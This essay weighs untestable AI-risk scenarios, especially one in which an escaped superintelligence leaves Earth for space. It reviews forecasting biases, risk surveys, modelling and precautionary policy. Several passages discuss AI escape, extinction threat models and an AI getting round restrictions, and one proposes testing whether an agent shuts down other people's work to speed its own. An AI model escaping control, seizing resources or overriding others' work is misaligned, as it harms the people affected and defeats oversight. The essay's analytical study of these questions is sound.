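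In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes the Istanbul experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He and Soares say the ocean-boiling scenario in their book isn't a prediction, but it may still affect readers as a prediction would.

### Picturing the outcome

An outcome may seem more likely just because people have pictured it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his chances were better than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no further difference.

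In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season match, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. So the effect doesn't always appear, even on closely related questions.

Carroll explained the results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. News coverage can influence this. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, though disease killed nearly a hundred times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred matched the coverage quite closely. (That could be partly because newspapers write about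 what readers already fear.)

Most people have seen many more films in which machines attack humanity than films like *Her* (2013), in which the AIs leave. Availability therefore probably makes extinction seem more likely to people who haven't followed the debate. For someone who has just read a good essay about AIs moving to the asteroid belt, it may instead make departure seem more likely.

Thinking of more examples doesn't always make something seem more likely. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes a 1991 experiment in which some people recalled six occasions when they had been assertive and others recalled twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence, but they rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few examples had been hard to find. Similarly, a worried person who struggles to list twelve ways AI could kill everyone might feel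 slightly reassured.

### What a list leaves out

Much of the debate about AI involves lists of the ways people might die or survive. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, tested how well people notice what is missing from a list. It used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every hundred failures came from each branch.

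In one study, people used a diagram of possible causes to estimate why a car fails to start. Some saw a version without the starter, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism). Those who saw the full diagram attributed 46.8% of failures to these three causes and "other" combined, so people who noticed the omissions should have attributed about that much to "other", but the group with the shortened diagram gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did only a little better, giving it 21.5% when the figure should have been 44.1%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all.

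*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which better-informed people made smaller errors but still didn't allow enough for what was missing. Nobody has the equivalent of 15 years' experience with escaped AIs, so people who make lists about them should probably leave more room for "something else" than feels natural. That means worried people should allow for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, and sceptics should do the same for ways of dying.

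The mechanics presumably believed, mistakenly, that the diagram covered most of the problems. This is a reason to be less confident that Cappelen and colleagues have listed most of the ways to survive.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking a description into specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

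Doctors also judge possibilities more likely when they are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50% on average. The rest saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same conditions as "none of the above" on the shorter list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

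The same thing could easily happen with AI. If someone divides 100% between extinction and "any other outcome", and then has to split "any other outcome" into departure, life in a reserve, trade with the AI and so on, their estimate of extinction will probably fall. If they instead split extinction into overheating, darkness, famine and war, it will probably rise. They haven't learned anything about AI in either case, unless the list reminded them of a possibility they had forgotten.

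Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 experienced doctors about a man of 67 who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of just one outcome:

- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living between one and ten years: 55%
- living more than ten years: 69%

In one study, the average probability estimates for a set of outcomes added up to 164%, even though exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. When medical students were asked only about surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People overestimate a specific outcome when it has several alternatives that aren't mentioned.

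The question "How likely is it that an AI would just leave?" is about one outcome considered alone. A person who answers 40% might also say 40% for extinction and 40% for a permanent zoo if asked about each on a different day. The answer isn't very useful until they have put numbers on the rival outcomes and made the total come to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at the same level of detail.

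Listing more ways something could happen doesn't always make it seem more likely, though. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two, as if they were averaging. Adding a far-fetched way of surviving to a list of sensible ones might therefore make survival look less likely. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that extra detail on their diagram made little difference, although splitting one branch into two did make the problem it represented seem more important.

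### The multiple stage fallacy

People can break a story into steps, give each a probability and multiply, instead of judging the story as a whole. Yudkowsky thinks this tends to produce answers that are much too low, and in a 2016 Facebook post he called it the multiple stage fallacy.

His example was Nate Silver, a well-known forecaster of elections. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. That comes to

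$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

or roughly the 2% that Silver published. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky sees three errors in estimates like this. The first is to forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one with a 50% chance at each. (These numbers are only an illustration.) His average chance of passing the first stage is 54%, and multiplying that by itself six times gives 2.5%. The correct answer is

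$$0.1 \times 0.9^6 + 0.9 \times 0.5^6 \approx 6.7\%$$

or nearly three times as much. By the time he has passed four stages, he is more likely than not to be the strong candidate, and forecasters should expect him to do well in the rest.

The steps to departure depend on one another, as the steps to extinction do. An AI that moved its factories into space before they overheated Earth probably had some reason to spare the people there, and the same reason would make it more likely to let sunlight past its solar collectors later. Someone who estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies them will underestimate the chance of departure.

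Another error is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way round it. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later summary of the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention. The third error Yudkowsky identifies is avoiding extreme probabilities. If each of six steps is really 95% likely and a cautious person calls each one 80%, they get 26% for all six instead of 74%. A sceptic who wants a lower estimate can get one by adding more steps.

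Critics replied that multiplying probabilities is valid as long as each number takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will succeed. Kaufman answered that his probabilities did depend on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was much more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

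One reader partly defended Yudkowsky. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well, so success would be very surprising and would probably have some explanation, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded. That would also make most of the later steps more likely, which is hard to allow for in advance.

The errors Yudkowsky describes are common, and two of them nearly always make the answer too low. But the critics are right that multiplying probabilities isn't a fallacy, and one election is thin evidence about a method. Avoiding this style of reasoning altogether, as he advises, seems worse than using it carefully, because people who don't break a scenario into steps have to judge it as a story, and the forecasters in Istanbul did that badly.

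*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes to an outcome can make people overestimate its probability. If there are ten independent ways for AI to kill everyone and each has a 1% chance, the total is just under 10%. Someone who assigns each one 5% because they are reluctant to go lower will get about 40%. A list of ten ways humanity could be saved can inflate the estimated chance of survival just as much.

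### Experiments on AI risk

All these experiments were about ordinary events, and there is less evidence on how people estimate the risk from AI. But the form of the question clearly matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public for its 2022 tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The difference came from the example probabilities shown to people, from asking for odds instead of a percentage, or from both.

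People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring may have affected the tournament's participants, whose background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' final median estimate for extinction was 3%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others had taken Ord's 10% as the most alarming respectable view and didn't want to go above it. But the experts might have arrived at 3% without the list, and nobody gave a comparable group a different list.

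A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compared 89 people's answers to the same anonymous survey before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour. Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

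The median rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one of them. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
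|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These four groups had begun with similar estimates. The pattern could arise because the newcomers were learning arguments that the others already knew, or because a vivid story has most effect on people hearing it for the first time. The study can't separate the two explanations. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of its authors. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

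People also became more confident, especially the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that these people had really changed their beliefs. It may be, but greater confidence doesn't show that the new beliefs were better. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, those who gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was right were correct only 73% of the time.

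In an online poll, members of a discussion forum voted on whether they found each of ten arguments for existential risk from AI compelling. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised one reader. Other readers wanted a question about how far each argument should move a person's estimate. The poll didn't include one, so its results can't show whether the arguments people found compelling changed anyone's mind.

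None of these studies tested the departure scenario. The Harvard survey wouldn't have been a good way to test it, because a listener who decided an AI would take the rest of the universe and leave Earth alone could still have counted that as severe disempowerment and given the same answer.

A better experiment would divide people at random into three groups. The first would read nothing, the second a single sentence saying that an AI might go into space and leave Earth alone, and the third the same idea as a story, with spacecraft and asteroid mines but no further evidence. Everyone would then divide 100% between extinction, departure and the other outcomes. If the single sentence lowered estimates of extinction as much as the story did, people had probably just overlooked the possibility. If the story lowered them much further, its details would account for the difference.

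## How can scenarios that cannot be tested be weighed?

An experiment like that could show how a story about asteroid mines changes people's estimates, but not whose estimates are right. People normally settle that by looking at how often something has happened before, working it out from a theory they agree on, or waiting to see what happens. None of these methods helps much yet with an AI beyond human control.

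Human extinction has no base rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that it would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. An AI moving to the asteroid belt would also be unprecedented. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects such a count would imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's technology.

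There is also no agreed theory to use instead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses ranging from 0% to almost 100%, and gives no estimate of its own because the uncertainty is too great.

Short-term results haven't shown who is better at forecasting long-term risks either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its 2022 participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it. People could confirm a forecast that AI would leave Earth, but by then it would be too late to decide whether to build it.

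### Where a forecast could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by reasoning from past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up what statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The debate about whether AI would leave Earth relies on similar comparisons. Endangered chimpanzees, thriving cockroaches and extinct mammoths each suggest a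 different future for humanity, and no fact about AI gives us a reason to choose one over the others.

A theory can help weigh a scenario that can't be tested, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Parts of the departure scenario are physical too, such as how hot Earth gets if an AI's factories use a given amount of energy, but there's no comparable theory of how much energy the AI would choose to use on Earth.

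Scenarios that cannot be tested can only be weighed by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation that anyone might produce. One of their examples is the idea that an AI will look for resources in space instead of on Earth, "so we don't need to be as worried". They object to treating such speculation as expert knowledge, but not to speculating.

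A good record on other questions might justify some trust in a forecaster, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scored better. (They have the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes.) The same rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher probability.

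They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and look for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make estimates of their own. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay argued similarly that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also wanted policies that would work well if the risk was high.

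An adviser who tells a minister not to worry because a superintelligence would just go to the asteroids is also relying on an estimate. Leaving out the number only makes that estimate harder to dispute. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He calls his numbers unstable and subjective, but thinks they communicate more than a phrase like "significant risk" and make productive disagreement easier.

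Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a good example of what forecasts can do. In mid-December 2021, the site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying an invasion wouldn't happen, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters had daily news about a kind of event that has happened many times. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a probability for extinction or departure has no authority of its own, though Hickman also seems right that people who refuse to give one still depend on one.

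### What a model would have to contain

A shared model sometimes helps people who can't agree on numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a dispute in California over old offshore oil platforms, which had divided oil companies, fishermen and environmental groups for decades. After someone introduced a model that made the assumptions and options explicit, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. However, they could inspect the platforms, which people can't do with speculative AI scenarios.

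Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would need before it could test the argument that AI will kill everyone. They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice points one at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be crude and still test Bob's argument, but it can't leave out the Moon's motion. (It also needs the Moon's diameter, which is easier to forget.)

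The hypothesis they examine is that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it's true. They set out an argument for it and work out what a model must contain to test each step:

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things like happiness and harm have to be made of simpler parts | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
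| A slightly wrong goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can change or dismantle nearly everything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue where most objects do nothing |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcome stands for human extinction | Coast Runners, a racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI can get round restrictions | At least one way round them, such as other agents it can influence or the ability to copy itself | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

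A model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. Chess, for example, is a poor model of medieval war. To prove anything with a model, experts must be able to find the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is the best. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, which has every other feature on the list.

This is why simple models don't settle the argument. A model that experts can solve has usually left out the people, the loopholes or the possibility of taking the planet apart, and each addition makes it harder to solve. Models too complex to solve are still useful for experiments, but people shouldn't run a real-world experiment with a very powerful AI unless they already know the extinction hypothesis is false. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods whether or not the danger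 is real.

A model of the departure scenario would need all of this, and some further features:

- Earth and a much larger region beyond it, with a cost and a delay for moving between them
- machines that build more machines, so that the AI needn't choose between Earth and space
- people who depend on Earth's temperature, sunlight and farmland
- people who can build another AI after the first one goes
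- an AI whose goal comes from some training process instead of from the person who wrote the model

A modeler could easily build the answer into the model by accident. For example, if the AI in the model were a single spaceship, it could reach the asteroids only by leaving Earth, whereas a real AI could reach them and also stay on Earth.

The AI's goal is the hardest part. A model could have the AI spare Earth whenever it values people more than what it would gain by using the planet. But how much it values people is what everyone wanted to know, and whoever wrote the model would have to make that number up. (The model would also represent humanity's welfare as a single number, which Kovarik and colleagues rule out.)

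It may be possible to split the question of whether AI would leave Earth alone into smaller ones. Climate scientists can calculate the effect of waste heat without modelling an AI, and researchers can study how training shapes goals without modelling the asteroid belt. Neither kind of research covers what an AI would do with those goals once it had the whole Solar System to work with, and that question matters more than the other two.

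### Separating evidence from ignorance

Perhaps people could at least describe their uncertainty better. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

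You have seen three of the six faces, and one of them has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a star. The chance is at least 1/6, because you know of one star among the six faces, and at most 4/6, because all three hidden faces might also have stars.

Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour. The 4/6 is Plausibility, which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against. He writes a person's whole position as three numbers that add up to one: $C$ for certainty that the event will happen, $N$ for certainty that it won't, and $I$ for ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

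$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The worried group in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. Lohn shows that this could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], the position of someone who thinks they know everything relevant and that three-quarters of it points to safety. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the position of someone who knows almost nothing. The probability is 25% in both cases, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second, a difference that would surely matter to a minister.

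The sceptics and the worried group might even have had equally strong evidence *for* catastrophe. [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 25%. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this, since nobody asked them.

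His method suits the departure scenario well. Suppose an AI has escaped for good, and someone thinks that 90% of what they'd need to know about its next move is missing. They divide the other 10% like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| What the AI does | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Earth alone | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Kills everyone | 4% | 94% | 40% |
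| Anything else | 5% | 95% | 50% |

Departure is 91% plausible, with almost no evidence in its favour, and extinction is 94% plausible. Unlike probabilities, the plausibilities of rival outcomes don't have to add up to 100%, so making departure more plausible needn't make extinction less so. This may explain part of the departure scenario's appeal. A reader of Kornetzke's essay can correctly conclude that an AI could well leave for the asteroids, and feel reassured, even though the essay gives little reason to doubt the alternatives.

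The probabilities in the table are also very sensitive to small changes in Belief. If a little more evidence led the person to raise the Belief in departure from 1% to 2%, its probability would rise from 10% to 18%.

Lohn acknowledges the method's limits. People still have to invent the numbers, and they have had less practice with these than with probabilities. There are also several ways to combine two experts' views, which can give very different answers. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If both instead assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one common rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%.

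Another problem with his formula for probability is that it gives 100% when there is slight evidence for an event and none against it, and zero divided by zero when we know nothing. We know so little about whether AI would leave Earth that it would be better to report the three numbers without calculating a probability from them.

Assigning a probability to possibilities people haven't thought of raises a similar problem. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines Cappelen and colleagues' calculation that four layers of safety, each with a 50% chance of failing, leave a 6.25% risk of destruction. If you add a fifth layer for "other survival stories", also at 50%, the risk falls to about 3.1%. If you then learn that this layer contains four separate stories and give each one 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi sees no sensible way to choose between these answers.

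### Questions to ask of a scenario

It's still possible to examine a scenario that nobody can test. Four questions seem useful:

- Does it explain why the AI does each thing it does?
- Would the same reasoning support the opposite outcome?
- Which parts can someone calculate?
- Which parts could show up in AI systems that exist now?

The departure scenario gives a good reason for an AI to go into space but usually none for it to spare Earth. In some versions, the AI has a reason to hold back because it cares slightly about people, wants only a little power, or fears that it's in a simulation, and a critic can ask how likely that reason is. The usual extinction scenario gives a reason for each step, but it assumes without argument that the AI cares nothing for people.

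The argument that AI would leave Earth is the easiest to reverse. A need for resources, a fear of people and great ability could each lead an AI to conquer Earth just as well as to leave it. The case for extinction partly has the same problem, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone has less to fear from them. If an argument supports opposite conclusions equally well, its conclusion may still be true, but the argument shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

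Calculation has given the firmest results. The figures for waste heat and sunlight rule out the version in which an AI grows without limit, pays no attention to people, and leaves them unharmed, but they can't show which of the remaining versions is likely.

Present systems could provide some evidence about restraint. A researcher might give an AI agent a computing job on a network where most machines are idle and a few are running other people's work. Nearly every scenario predicts that the agent will use the idle machines first. It would be more informative to see whether it *also* shuts down the other people's work when that would make its own job slightly faster. If it did so regularly, the hope that AIs will take the plentiful resources and leave the rest would look much weaker. If it didn't, that would be mildly encouraging, though it might have learned only that testers dislike such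 behaviour. (The METR question wouldn't help here, because it is only about whether an AI could escape.)

### Acting with caution

People have to decide what to do about AI before these questions are settled. One approach is the precautionary principle, which Vredenburgh describes roughly as a rule against choosing policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. In the debate about survival stories in the journal Philosophy of AI, she thinks the approach has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on people who are confident that humanity will survive. On that reading, someone who relies on departure has to show that an AI would leave Earth alone, not just that it might.

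Price (2023) similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He notes that NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. For AI, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a better standard, though only as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

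Departure can't come close to meeting that standard. Suppose an AI has just a 1% chance of escaping for good, and everyone dies unless it leaves Earth alone. Keeping the risk of extinction to one in ten million would require the AI to leave Earth alone in all but one of every 100,000 escapes, and nobody could be that sure it would on the present evidence.

The obvious objection is that a rule like this can forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts this but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those probabilities, so this reply wouldn't satisfy them. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Chappell, in *X-risk agnosticism*, concludes more modestly that society should spend *something* on investigating and reducing the risk unless we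 can rule out disaster with extreme confidence. That seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to settle on a probability, but it leaves open how much to spend.

Vredenburgh worries instead that the principle gives different answers depending on how many decisions you consider at once. It would allow each slightly better model, which adds very little risk and brings real benefits, but it might forbid the whole series. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes the next harder to stop, which should count against it, and that at some point the risk must cross whatever threshold the principle sets. They admit that it may be hard in practice to tell when that has happened.

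Caution can also backfire. Grossi suggests that funding for nuclear research largely disappeared after the accidents at Chornobyl and elsewhere, leaving the world with older and less safe reactors than it might have had. He thinks a ban on AI that eventually failed could likewise leave people with outdated methods for controlling whatever came next. Noah Smith's proposal to develop space early could reduce the pressure on Earth, but it could also backfire by giving an escaped AI a refuge.

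It therefore makes sense to start with measures that are worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, such as limits on what an AI agent can reach from inside a company's network. These limits protect against ordinary accidents and theft if superintelligence never arrives, and they make escape harder if it does, whether the AI would have dismantled Earth or left it alone. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is much harder to judge, because it would give up a great deal if the risk is negligible and might be worth almost any sacrifice if it isn't.
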